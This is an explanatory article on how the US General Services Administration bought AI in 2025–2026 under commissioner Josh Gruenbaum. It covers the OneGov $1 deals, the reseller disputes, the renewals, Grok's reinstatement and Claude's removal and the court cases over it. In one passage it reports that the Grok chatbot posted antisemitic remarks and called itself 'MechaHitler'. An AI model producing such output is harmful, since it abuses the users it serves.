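# Josh Gruenbaum and the US government's purchase of AI in 2025

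## The Federal Acquisition Service and Gruenbaum's plans for it

Josh Gruenbaum is an American lawyer and former investment banker who ran the Federal Acquisition Service (FAS), the US government's central buying office, from early 2025 to April 2026. FAS is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys common goods and services for other agencies. During his tenure, GSA arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other AI products for a dollar or less. The deals were part of a wider plan for the government to buy as a single customer, which Gruenbaum promoted in letters, interviews and speeches.

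Gruenbaum came to the job from finance. He took a law degree and an MBA at New York University, worked at the investment bank Moelis & Company, and then spent almost five years as a director on the credit team of the investment firm KKR. He seems to have had no earlier job in government, according to Federal News Network's *GSA’s new leadership mostly comes from tech, finance sectors*. Stephen Ehikian, GSA's acting administrator, named him commissioner in an email to staff on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration. Some accounts date the formal appointment to February, but Ehikian (2025) already gave him the title in *Assistance with Terminating, Descoping, and Justifying Consulting Contracts*, a letter to agency heads of 6 February. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-KKR and Moelis Banker Wooed by Consultants Who Fear DOGE Cuts* (2025) called the post "normally a backwater appointment",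 but the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk first led, made it more important.

### How an agency buys software

The Multiple Award Schedule (the schedule) is GSA's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, from which any federal agency can order. A department that needs a thousand licences for office software can look up the product, pick a seller, and pay the listed price or negotiate a discount. This is quicker than drawing up requirements, inviting bids and signing its own contract. For orders below a set size, nobody has to check again whether the price is fair, because GSA did so when it awarded the schedule contract, as the contracts lawyer Cy Alba explained in comments that his firm, PilieroMazza, republished.

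The seller is often a reseller, a company such as Carahsoft that holds a government contract and sells other firms' products through it. The reseller adds a markup to the manufacturer's price. If the manufacturer charges $100 a licence and the markup is 6%, the department pays $106,000 for its thousand licences and the reseller keeps $6,000. Resellers grew into this role because selling to the government means meeting its many requirements on cybersecurity, small-business contracting and the workings of its contracts, according to Washington Technology's *GSA expands contract reviews to resellers* (2025). Some also provide technical services such as integration, customisation, training and support, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

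### What the commissioner can decide

The commissioner's office runs the government-wide contracts, so he can negotiate what goes into the catalogue and at what price, but much else is outside his control. Under the federal statute, which GovInfo publishes, the GSA administrator appoints the commissioner, who works under the administrator's "direction and control". The administrator can also add "such other related functions as the Administrator considers appropriate" to the job, according to FindLaw's *40 U.S.C. § 303*.

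Gruenbaum also could not cancel another agency's contracts. When Ehikian opened the review of consulting contracts in February 2025, he asked each agency head to fill in a survey saying whether the agency would terminate each contract and, if not, why the work was essential. GSA listed the contracts and pressed agencies to cut them, but each agency made the decision.

The commissioner has even less control over the procurement rules. A council made up of GSA, the Defense Department, NASA and the White House budget office is responsible for the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook that agencies follow when they buy anything from software to military equipment. The budget office's procurement branch led the 2025 rewrite. In its priorities for 2026 and 2027, GSA assigned the goal of reforming procurement to Larry Allen, who heads the agency's policy office. When Gruenbaum spoke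 about AI and the rewrite, he was describing a project he took part in but did not run.

### OneGov

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14240, *Eliminating Waste and Saving Taxpayer Dollars by Consolidating Procurement* (White House, 2025). It put federal spending on common goods and services at about $490 billion a year and called for GSA to take over the buying. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the order gave the GSA administrator 90 days to submit a plan and the budget office 30 days to put him in charge of government-wide IT contracts. GSA then oversaw a little more than $110 billion in products and services under contract. On those figures, full consolidation would have made it about four times as large a buyer. A second order, signed on 16 April, told agencies to prefer commercial products to custom-built ones.

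GSA launched OneGov on 29 April 2025. Under the programme, GSA negotiates one set of software prices and standard terms directly with the manufacturer, and any agency can then order on them. GSA tied OneGov to the April order in its launch announcement, though the idea of a single buyer was in the March order. Gruenbaum called the launch "a big win for both government and industry" and expected the method to work for other categories of goods. GSA planned to extend it to hardware, platforms, infrastructure and cybersecurity services.

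The saving was supposed to come from pooling agencies' purchases. Individual agencies had been negotiating separate, smaller discounts with Salesforce, but an agreement in May based the price on the volume that the whole government bought (GSA, 2025). In a statement for a GSA webinar that month, Gruenbaum said the government would act with "one federal wallet". But the Salesforce discount ran only to 30 November 2025, and Google's 71% cut in the price of its Workspace office software was also temporary. Gruenbaum presented the early deals as "a harbinger for the next phase", in which companies would commit to low prices for longer. Until they did, an agency that moved its staff onto a discounted product could not know what it would pay a year later.

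By April 2026, OneGov had produced more than 20 contracts, and at least 16 of the government's 24 largest agencies had used them, according to Federal News Network's *Gruenbaum leaving as GSA FAS commissioner*. GSA estimated that OneGov and related consolidation had saved or avoided more than $1.1 billion in spending, a little over 1% of the $82 billion the government spends on IT each year. The avoided spending is uncertain because it depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought and at what price.

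### The letters to consultants and resellers

While OneGov took shape, Gruenbaum pressed the government's existing suppliers for cuts, sending four rounds of letters in the first half of 2025.

The first went to ten large consulting and IT firms, including Deloitte, Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton and Leidos, which together expected $65 billion in federal fees in 2025 and later years. Each had to justify its work agency by agency in language a 15-year-old could follow, and to offer a dollar figure for savings by 31 March. GSA also wanted to know how much of the work the firms billed by the hour, which a senior GSA official told the Financial Times the government could not readily get from its own fragmented systems. The official thought each firm "would do well" to find savings of 25 to 30%, according to The Irish Times' *Deloitte is hit hardest by Trump’s spending clampdown on consultants*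 (2025), a reprint of the Financial Times report. Some executives objected that GSA had lumped strategic advice with giant IT projects, and others found it odd for a client to ask its suppliers what to cut.

In an April reply, reported in FedScoop's *‘Unimpressed’ GSA gives consulting firms new deadline in quest to terminate contracts*, Gruenbaum called the offers "wholly insufficient, to the point of being insulting" and asked for a second round within days. He warned that firms that failed to provide "dramatic cost reductions" could expect the government to end their projects and put the work out to competitors. GSA contacted a second group of consultants in May and a last group of six strategy firms, including McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, on 26 June.

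In that June letter, GSA's *Federal Consultant Contract Review and Assessment* (2025), Gruenbaum presumed that most or all of the firms' work was not core to any agency's mission. He asked for prices tied to measurable results instead of hours. He also said he would not find a reply credible unless it identified meaningful waste, so a firm that thought its contracts were sound had no acceptable answer. The letter seems meant more to start a negotiation than to gather information.

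Gruenbaum also wrote in June that the consulting review had saved $23.3 billion through terminated multi-year awards. In July GSA attributed about $12 billion in savings to consulting contracts, out of $52 billion for its whole procurement review. One possible reason for the gap is how the government counts savings. Many multi-year contracts have a high ceiling that spending never reaches, so cancelling one can "save" money nobody was going to spend. The Financial Times had raised this problem about DOGE's figures in March, and found that about half of DOGE's 7,100 claimed cancellations lacked enough information for an outside audit.

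On 28 May, in GSA's *Value-Added Reseller (VAR) Spend Review* (2025), Gruenbaum asked ten resellers, including Carahsoft and Dell, to list what they paid the manufacturer and what they added for every open federal contract. He wrote that GSA might use the answers to set a "mark-up cap". He said in a statement to the trade press that the markups often amounted to "a 5%-7% tax on the American people for very little benefit".

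He later sought to limit the markup to 5%. Federal News Network reported that this became one of his most controversial efforts, with strong pushback from inside and outside government. On his own numbers, the gain would have been modest. He had complained of markups of 5 to 7%, so on a licence that costs the reseller $100, the limit would save the agency between nothing and $2. Even if the entire $82 billion IT budget passed through resellers, markups at those rates would total about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. A large discount from the manufacturer, such as Google's, saves an agency far more than eliminating the reseller's whole margin would, which is an argument for putting OneGov first. The limit would matter most for resellers with unusually high markups, and some do seem to exist. MeriTalk reported that in January 2026 Gruenbaum wrote of "significant variance" in both the services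 and the markups that GSA had found.

The plan also faces a legal objection. Asked about capping resellers' profits under a similar plan at the Defense Department, Alba said that the government is not supposed to ask for any cost information under a fixed-price contract. Alba added that the market decides what is fair for commercial products, and a buyer who dislikes the markup can go elsewhere. The objection is especially awkward for GSA, which had already found the schedule prices fair and reasonable.

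By January 2026 the tone had softened. GSA issued an open request for information on 22 January, and Gruenbaum wanted to hear from resellers "about the value they add to the government", in the words GSA published. Lawyers in *GSA Seeks Industry Input On "Value Added" By IT Resellers* (2026) read the request as a hint of limits to come. The request drew 136 responses. GSA's summary placed a reseller's value in services such as integration and compliance support, according to Price Reporter's *GSA Shares Results of SIN 33411 VAR Industry RFI*. Price Reporter is a consultancy that advises companies on GSA contracts, so it has an interest in that reading.

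When Gruenbaum left, Federal News Network reported that industry thought the letters had brought little direct change but had given GSA some data that it used to help establish OneGov. This can be only partly right, because the reseller letters went out a month after OneGov's launch. The replies to them could have helped GSA bargain over later agreements, but not design the programme.

The letters also damaged goodwill. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Gruenbaum's "sometimes brusque approach" had damaged relations with technology and consulting companies, according to IT Brew's *Woke AI not yet part of private–public partnerships* (2025). Gruenbaum disputed this. He said in a statement, "We are tough, but fair," and told the newspaper that all the negotiations had taken place in good faith.

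### What he said about AI and buying

Gruenbaum made his best-known remark on AI on 7 August 2025, at a supplier symposium that Leidos held in Oxon Hill, Maryland. Leidos was one of the ten firms whose savings he had called insulting in April. Its chief executive, who moderated, told him "we welcome a more empowered GSA". Earlier administrations had also promised to rewrite the FAR, but Gruenbaum said that "this time is different" because of the business sense of the people in charge and because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could take over some of the "laborious, monotonous human labor" in procurement.

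In MeriTalk's account of the speech, Gruenbaum's claim was about speed. He said lawyers, policymakers and other experts still had to be involved, so he was not proposing to let software write the rules. He named no tool and did not estimate the hours saved. Trump had given the council 180 days from mid-April for the overhaul, but meeting that deadline would not by itself have proved Gruenbaum right, because the White House could have hurried the rewrite without AI.

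At the same event he said that he wanted to get "GSA back to its core roots" as the government's back office for procurement, and credited that return with making OneGov possible. History supports his description, since Congress set up GSA in 1949 to centralise purchasing. The administration had made the same point before he did, when Ehikian told staff on 20 January that the agency was "recommitting itself to its founding purpose". Gruenbaum's acting successor repeated it in June 2026, according to Wakeman (2026) in *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*. Returning to this purpose commits GSA to central buying, but leaves open how much it should steer agencies towards particular products, including AI.

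Gruenbaum liked the phrase "market tension" and used it in two senses. In a Financial Times interview in July 2025, he meant pressure on prices. His team compared large contracts with cheaper alternatives, and rival vendors were ready to compete. In September, discussing the deal for Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, he told the Wall Street Journal that GSA liked "strong competition and market tension between these models and these companies". This time he gave the example of a company that adds "a cool feature" and spurs the others to do the same (Roytburg, 2025, *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*). Every major model was on offer for a dollar or less, so vendors could hardly compete on price. His remark commits him to conditions that can be checked: several suppliers on the contracts, terms short enough that none becomes permanent, and agencies that can still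 afford to switch when the low prices end. GSA kept the terms short, saying it wanted to stop one model from dominating. Keeping agencies able to switch is harder, because staff build their work around whichever tool they have.

He was vaguer about what the models should be like. Trump had signed an order against "woke" AI, aimed at what the administration saw as ideological bias in language models. In September 2025 Gruenbaum told IT Brew that it would not "make sense" to negotiate over the order before the government had issued guidance on it, but that the AI companies "know that these are our expectations going forward". At that point no contract term backed up this warning. OpenAI's head of government business said the company was still waiting to learn how to certify compliance.

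In the July interview, which took place after Musk had left DOGE, Gruenbaum told the Financial Times that the cost-cutting would continue for the whole of the Trump administration (Edwards, 2026, *GSA's Josh Gruenbaum*). At Oxon Hill in August, he repeated that this was "an administration-long effort". He left before it was finished, but central buying has continued. In July 2026, GSA's deputy administrator, Mike Lynch, planned to bring more kinds of products into OneGov and put OneGov's savings at $1.2 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Mike Lynch*). In November, the agency gave Gruenbaum's old post to Jennifer Hill, who, like him, had come to GSA from finance (Robles, 2026, *GSA names new acquisition chief after months with acting leader*).

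## The deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at a dollar or less

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly approached GSA in May 2025, within weeks of OneGov's launch. On 6 August GSA announced that any federal agency could buy a year's access to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of the chatbot for large organisations, for $1. Gruenbaum said in the announcement, "We encourage other American AI technology companies to follow OpenAI's lead." Anthropic did so on 12 August, offering Claude for $1 to Congress and the federal courts as well as to agencies. On 21 August Google offered Gemini for 47 cents.

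At prices this low, the companies were presumably competing for users and for the contracts that might follow. Other AI companies made offers that autumn.

| Vendor and product | Price and unit | Length as announced | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year | Chatbot, training and a user community, with 60 days' unlimited use of advanced models |
| Anthropic: Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year | Newest models as they come out, technical support |
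| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | "Through 2026" | Gemini models, search, image and video generation, the NotebookLM research tool, ready-made and custom AI agents |
| xAI: Grok | $0.42 per agency | 18 months | Grok models |
| Meta: Llama | Free | No fixed term | Models that anyone can download |
| Microsoft: Microsoft 365, Copilot | Discounted | 36 months | Office software and an AI assistant |
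| Perplexity | $1 or less per agency | From November 2025 | AI search engine |

It is unclear whether Anthropic's offer was priced per agency or per user. GSA announced it as $1 per agency, but by autumn 2026 the trade press was describing it as $1 per user. A department with 80,000 staff would pay $1 in the first case and $80,000 in the second, both far below a commercial price.

### Who made the deals

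Gruenbaum's part in the three August deals is known mostly from his own statements. Each announcement included one, after a statement from Michael Rigas, who had by then replaced Ehikian as acting administrator. In the Gemini announcement, Gruenbaum said the offer would give agencies "vital flexibility in GSA's marketplace", which fits his wish for several competing suppliers. His office also ran the schedule contracts through which agencies ordered the products. But GSA's announcements do not identify who negotiated the deals or who proposed a price of $1.

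The vendors may well have proposed the prices. Under the procedure in GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update*, a company that wants to make a limited-time offer submits its own prices or discounts for GSA to consider. If Altman did make the first approach, the OpenAI deal began in much the same way. That approach would have come in May, when Ehikian was still running GSA. Rigas was running it when the deals were announced. Laura Stanton, who succeeded Gruenbaum as acting commissioner, is mainly responsible for the 2026 renewals.

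Gruenbaum publicly defended the deals. When Bloomberg asked whether the $1 price would buy OpenAI the government's future loyalty, he replied that no agency would have to renew after the first year. "This is almost like it's a trial run in some ways," he said, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Enterprise to the executive branch workforce for $1*.

### What GSA signed

GSA called the OpenAI agreement a "landmark" partnership. Legally, it was a modification of an existing contract, made without a new competition. This became public because a competitor complained to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears challenges to federal contract awards. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA had put ChatGPT on Carahsoft's schedule contract in June 2024, before Gruenbaum joined the agency and more than a year before the announcement. GSA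 later revised the contract's price list to include the $1 offer. GAO found in a companion decision that GSA handled Claude the same way, adding it to Carahsoft's contract in July 2025 and then changing the price.

GSA's contract was with Carahsoft, not with OpenAI or Anthropic. Carahsoft's purchase guide for Claude advertised the $1 deal as "available exclusively" on its schedule contract, which also covers products from more than 300 other companies. An anonymous executive at a reseller thought the publicity had confused agencies about a simple purchase. The executive said in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* that a OneGov offer was still "like any other line item" on the schedule.

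This was awkward because the programme was supposed to deal directly with manufacturers, and Gruenbaum had complained about resellers' markups. The Gemini announcement praised "direct engagement with original equipment manufacturers", but the offer involved Carahsoft. Lawrence Hale, a senior official in GSA's IT buying office, had talked in June 2025 of trying to "flip" the relationship between manufacturers and resellers. By December he was saying that getting a large manufacturer onto the schedule "takes time" and that manufacturers could not do everything resellers did. Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, told FedScoop that OpenAI had to balance the wish for direct contracts against how quickly the parties could move. Perplexity became the first AI company to sign directly with GSA, in November 2025.

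The reseller had little effect on the price while the product cost a dollar, but it matters more at renewal, when there is a substantial price to mark up.

### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage, a small Virginia business that sells AI services to government, filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 15 August 2025 and later added the Gemini deal, according to *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025). Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer.

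Chaillan complained that the products were ordinary commercial versions that had not passed the government's security checks. ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without authorisation from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, and Ask Sage argued that agencies could not assess the risk without that authorisation. He seems to have been right about ChatGPT's status, since it received FedRAMP's "Low" authorisation only in early 2026. His case against Claude was weaker, because GSA said that Claude for Government supported work at FedRAMP's "High" level, which covers sensitive unclassified material. Ask Sage also argued that neither product met the export-control rules on military technology, which would keep the Defense Department from using them for much of its work.

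Ask Sage objected that the price was too low, citing the rule that the government should buy commercial products at prices based on a catalogue or the market. Comparable AI tools cost $20 to $35 per user per month. The objection is unusual, as rules on reasonable prices exist mainly to stop the government paying too much. Chaillan made a stronger point about later years, telling Washington Technology that these were one-year deals with "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Ask Sage argued that a nearly free first year would lock agencies in and reduce later competition. It also complained that GSA had broken with its own OneGov strategy by going through a reseller.

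GAO dismissed both protests on 18 December 2025. It hears challenges to contract awards but generally does not review changes to existing contracts, which it treats as contract administration. It makes an exception when a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, because the government should normally put new work out to competition. Ask Sage argued that the exception applied only after GSA had asked for a dismissal. GAO replied that only an actual or prospective bidder for the contract could raise the point. Ask Sage was a supplier to Carahsoft, which had carried Ask Sage's products on the same contract since September 2024.

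GAO therefore never decided whether $1 was a proper price, whether the products were secure enough, or whether the deals would lock agencies in. Under the same reasoning, a small AI company that sells to the government through Carahsoft cannot complain to GAO when Carahsoft lists a rival product for a dollar, even though it is among the firms most exposed to such a deal.

### Tillipman on buying-in and lock-in

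Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, wrote about lock-in in a March 2026 paper. She compares the $1 price to a loss leader, a product that a shop sells at a loss to bring in customers. In a passage quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says the low price makes the purchase look exciting and nearly free of risk, while "the true economics" come later.

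Tillipman's legal starting point is buying-in, the federal procurement rules' term for bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. The rules do not ban it outright, but contracting officers are supposed to prevent the seller from recovering the loss through inflated follow-on prices. Outsiders cannot tell whether the $1 deals met this definition, because they cannot see the vendors' costs and intentions. Her argument does not depend on the answer, because the danger to the agency is the same whatever the vendor intended.

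The danger grows while the product is cheap, as staff write prompts, store projects and arrange their routines around one tool. The agency may also lose some of its capacity to do the work without it. Tillipman concedes that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in, in which data or systems work with only one product. She thinks the lock-in is behavioural. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," she said at a webinar in August 2026, adding that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

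When the offer ends, an agency that wants to leave has to pay for another product and change habits its staff have formed over months. The vendor knows this, so the agency has less bargaining power than it did at the start. Tillipman concludes that agencies need to secure their exit rights and later prices before they adopt a tool. She proposes binding prices for the period after the promotion, limits on pilots, tracking of how dependent agencies become, and public disclosure of the full terms as a condition of taking part in OneGov.

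Little of this was in place in the summer of 2026. According to Carahsoft's website, Google's customers "must renew at a per user price", but the site didn't list the price. Under the terms on OpenAI's page, subscriptions would not renew automatically and prices would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page listed only an end date.

GSA answers that the low price was meant to let agencies experiment. Stanton said in GSA's announcement of the OpenAI renewal that agencies had "wanted the ability to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". An agency could compare several chatbots for a dollar each, which it could not easily have done at $30 a user. Emily Murphy, a former GSA administrator, made a related point about the cost of fitting a product into an agency's systems. An agency that paid full price for the licences would have to pay that on top of the licence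 fees.

But Gruenbaum's reply that nobody had to renew does not answer Tillipman's objection, because the kind of lock-in she describes can happen without a contract. The risk also depends heavily on how an agency ran its trial. Giving two tools to a few hundred people and measuring the results would keep its options open. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, which is closer to adoption than to a trial.

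### The $1.4 billion in savings

In September 2026, GSA estimated that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion since its launch. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to the AI agreements, which it said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain in the announcement how it calculated the savings.

The estimated savings come to $400 per employee, or about $33 a month over a year, which is near the top of the $20 to $35 that Ask Sage cited as the commercial price. GSA would get about the same total by assuming that all 3.5 million employees would otherwise have had a full-price licence for a year. At $20 a month, the same assumption would give $840 million. These calculations use only published numbers, and GSA may have reached its figure in some other way.

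People who have access to the tools also don't necessarily use them. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI counted a little over 1 million users that summer, including those in state and local governments. A million licences at commercial prices would cost $240 million to $420 million a year. Claude and Gemini users would add to that, but neither Anthropic nor Google gave FedScoop a user count.

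The reported savings also rose quickly. In July, GSA's deputy administrator put savings from all of OneGov at $1.2 billion, but on 13 August Smeltzer attributed $1.4 billion to the AI offers alone, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). GSA may have added older orders to the total or changed how it counted savings.

The $1.4 billion is better read as the list value of what the vendors gave away than as money agencies would otherwise have spent. The saving is real, since agencies got a product worth something for almost nothing, but few of them would have bought a $30 licence for every employee, including those who never opened the program.

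### The renewals of 2026

The August 2025 offers were originally due to last about a year, and by the summer of 2026 all three were set to end on 30 September. Smeltzer warned in August that prices would "eventually increase".

OpenAI was the first to settle. On 10 September GSA announced an agreement, running from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, that gives agencies a 50% discount on each token, the fragment of text in which AI companies measure usage. An agency whose use would cost $1 million at OpenAI's normal rates pays $500,000, compared with $1 a year earlier. There is no minimum order, and OpenAI waived its licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). State, local and tribal governments can also buy on these terms. Agencies can order directly from OpenAI as well as through resellers, which brings the deal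 closer to OneGov's original aim.

Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then also moved to usage-based prices, at a 40% discount and with no minimum purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, contrasted these terms with warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester that usage-based charges are hard to predict. A few heavy users can account for much of the bill, so an agency that gets its staff to use AI may overrun its budget.

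Google has kept its 47-cent price for now. It extended the offer to 15 November, and two days after that date, GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027, as Will (2026) reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

Chaillan was right that agencies could not tell in 2025 what the second year would cost. OpenAI's page on Carahsoft's website had suggested prices based on the number of users, but the company ended up charging by usage. Because the discounts are set as percentages, what agencies pay still depends on the vendors' normal rates.

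GSA evidently had some bargaining power left, however, because it got large discounts from two vendors while a third was still almost free. The worst predictions have not come true, including that of Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, who had imagined the price going from $1 a year to "a million dollars a minute". The OpenAI deal also includes a promise of most-favoured pricing, a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's pages. Tillipman had asked for such protections, but she wanted them before agencies adopted the tools.

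The best evidence for her argument comes from HHS. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, the department gave notice that it would award Anthropic a contract without competition to keep Claude running. It wrote that only Claude could meet its needs, such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. Rival chatbots do all of these, and HHS had been the first agency to take up OpenAI's $1 offer. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports Tillipman's view that the notice looked like an admission of dependence, and that avoiding the trouble of a switch is "not a normal justification" for skipping competition.

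HHS called the award a stopgap until it could hold a competition among several vendors. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had already begun moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

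## Grok's return to the schedule and Claude's removal

President Trump gave that order on 27 February 2026, and Gruenbaum announced the end of Anthropic's OneGov deal the same day. Six months earlier, he had told his staff to put xAI's chatbot, Grok, back on the schedule because the White House wanted it there. Neither decision was based on price. They suggest that the commissioner could decide little for himself once the White House took an interest in a vendor.

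### Grok

Most of what the public knows about how Grok got onto the schedule comes from emails and interviews that WIRED published in August 2025. In early June, GSA's leaders met xAI to look for work that its software could automate or simplify, according to an email quoted in Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm*. The leaders left the meeting enthusiastic. One employee told WIRED that staff kept asking "Are you sure?" and that the leaders answered, "No we gotta have Grok." It is unclear whether Gruenbaum was one of those leaders.

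The White House probably wasn't behind GSA leaders' early enthusiasm for working with xAI. Musk, who had just left DOGE, was quarrelling with Trump in public that month, and Fortune (2025) reported that Trump threatened to cut the government contracts of all Musk's companies.

GSA added xAI to the schedule. Then, in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Within days xAI launched Grok for Government and advertised its place on the schedule. The Pentagon awarded xAI a $200 million contract the same month. But by August Grok's GSA listing had disappeared from Carahsoft's website, and GSA had left xAI out of the round of deals that covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

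GSA said that Grok was still under review and that all companies remained under consideration, FedScoop reported. Two people involved suspected that xAI had lost its contract because of the antisemitic posts, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*, which summarises WIRED's reporting. They were guessing, though the timing fits.

In late August Gruenbaum emailed his staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH". WIRED obtained the email, and Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* quotes it. The email is good evidence of what Gruenbaum told his staff but weaker evidence of what the White House told him, because it doesn't identify who gave the instruction or why.

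GSA announced the xAI deal on 25 September. Agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version for $0.42 each until March 2027, the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement at that point, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help install them. Musk chose 42 cents as a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune cites. The agreement offered agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's security levels, which suggests the 42-cent version did not meet those standards.

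In the announcement, Gruenbaum called wide access to advanced models essential to efficient and accountable government, and thanked xAI for committing engineers. He also cited competition between vendors in comments to the Wall Street Journal. These reasons are compatible with the email, since GSA's leaders had wanted Grok in June, but in giving them he did not mention the instruction he had passed on a month earlier.

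More than 30 advocacy groups objected in a letter to the White House budget office. They argued that using Grok went against the administration's own effort to keep "ideological bias" out of government AI, according to Datamation. A GSA official replied that the agency was "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks" and had tried to find the root cause of Grok's problems. FedScoop reported that GSA had run safety tests on Grok 3 and Grok 4 after the posts. Testing is a reasonable response to the worry that Grok might abuse its users again, but it covers only the versions tested, and xAI can change the model afterwards. Testing is less useful for addressing the complaint about bias, which is harder to measure.

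### Claude

Anthropic lost its access in a dispute over how customers may use Claude. Its terms for national-security customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, because it did not think Claude was safe for either purpose. The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools.

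On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the law provides for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

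The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try AI models from several companies. Edward Forst, by then GSA's administrator, said the agency stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Gruenbaum announced on social media that GSA had terminated the OneGov deal for all three branches of government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that he tied the decision to Trump's order. Dear Hueman, a small website that credits Reuters for its account, quotes him as saying that keeping a business relationship with Anthropic would be "irresponsible to the American people and dangerous to our nation".

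Trump's order addressed federal agencies. Gruenbaum's announcement went further because the OneGov deal also covered Congress and the courts, which do not take orders from the president. But Trump had also written that the government would "not do business with them again", and GSA could hardly comply while keeping a contract open for the other two branches.

Agencies began removing Claude at once. HHS told its staff that it was disabling Claude but would preserve their history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, told Anthropic it was shutting Claude down. Alexandra Givens, head of the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, said that punishing a company for setting conditions on its product "makes us all less safe". Senator Elizabeth Warren,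 a Democrat, asked whether the administration was retaliating because Anthropic would not help to "mass surveil American communities or build killer robots".

### The injunction and the later rulings

Anthropic sued government agencies and their heads, including GSA and Forst, in federal court in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find another vendor, as Anthropic itself agreed, but that the government had probably broken the law by going further. Her opinion, posted online as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, calls the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had received neither the notice nor the chance to respond that contractors normally get before the government bars them.

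Lin's order barred agencies from enforcing Trump's directive or any action they had taken in response to it, including GSA's removal of Claude. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) still let agencies take any lawful step that had been open to them before the directive. She delayed the order for seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay.

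The government appealed on 2 April, the day the delay ran out. On 3 April GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic "to the status quo in effect prior to February 27", including its place on the schedule. Claude had been off the schedule for five weeks. GSA gave the injunction as its only reason. FedScoop reported that federal employees were using Claude under the OneGov deal again by the summer. But Anthropic had told the court in March that one of its partners had already switched from Claude to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, according to Lin's opinion.

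Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, the right to due process and administrative law, and she set aside the agencies' actions to carry out the directive. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security.

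Hegseth had issued the supply-chain designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under one of them separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court disagreed with the first court and ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was his job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

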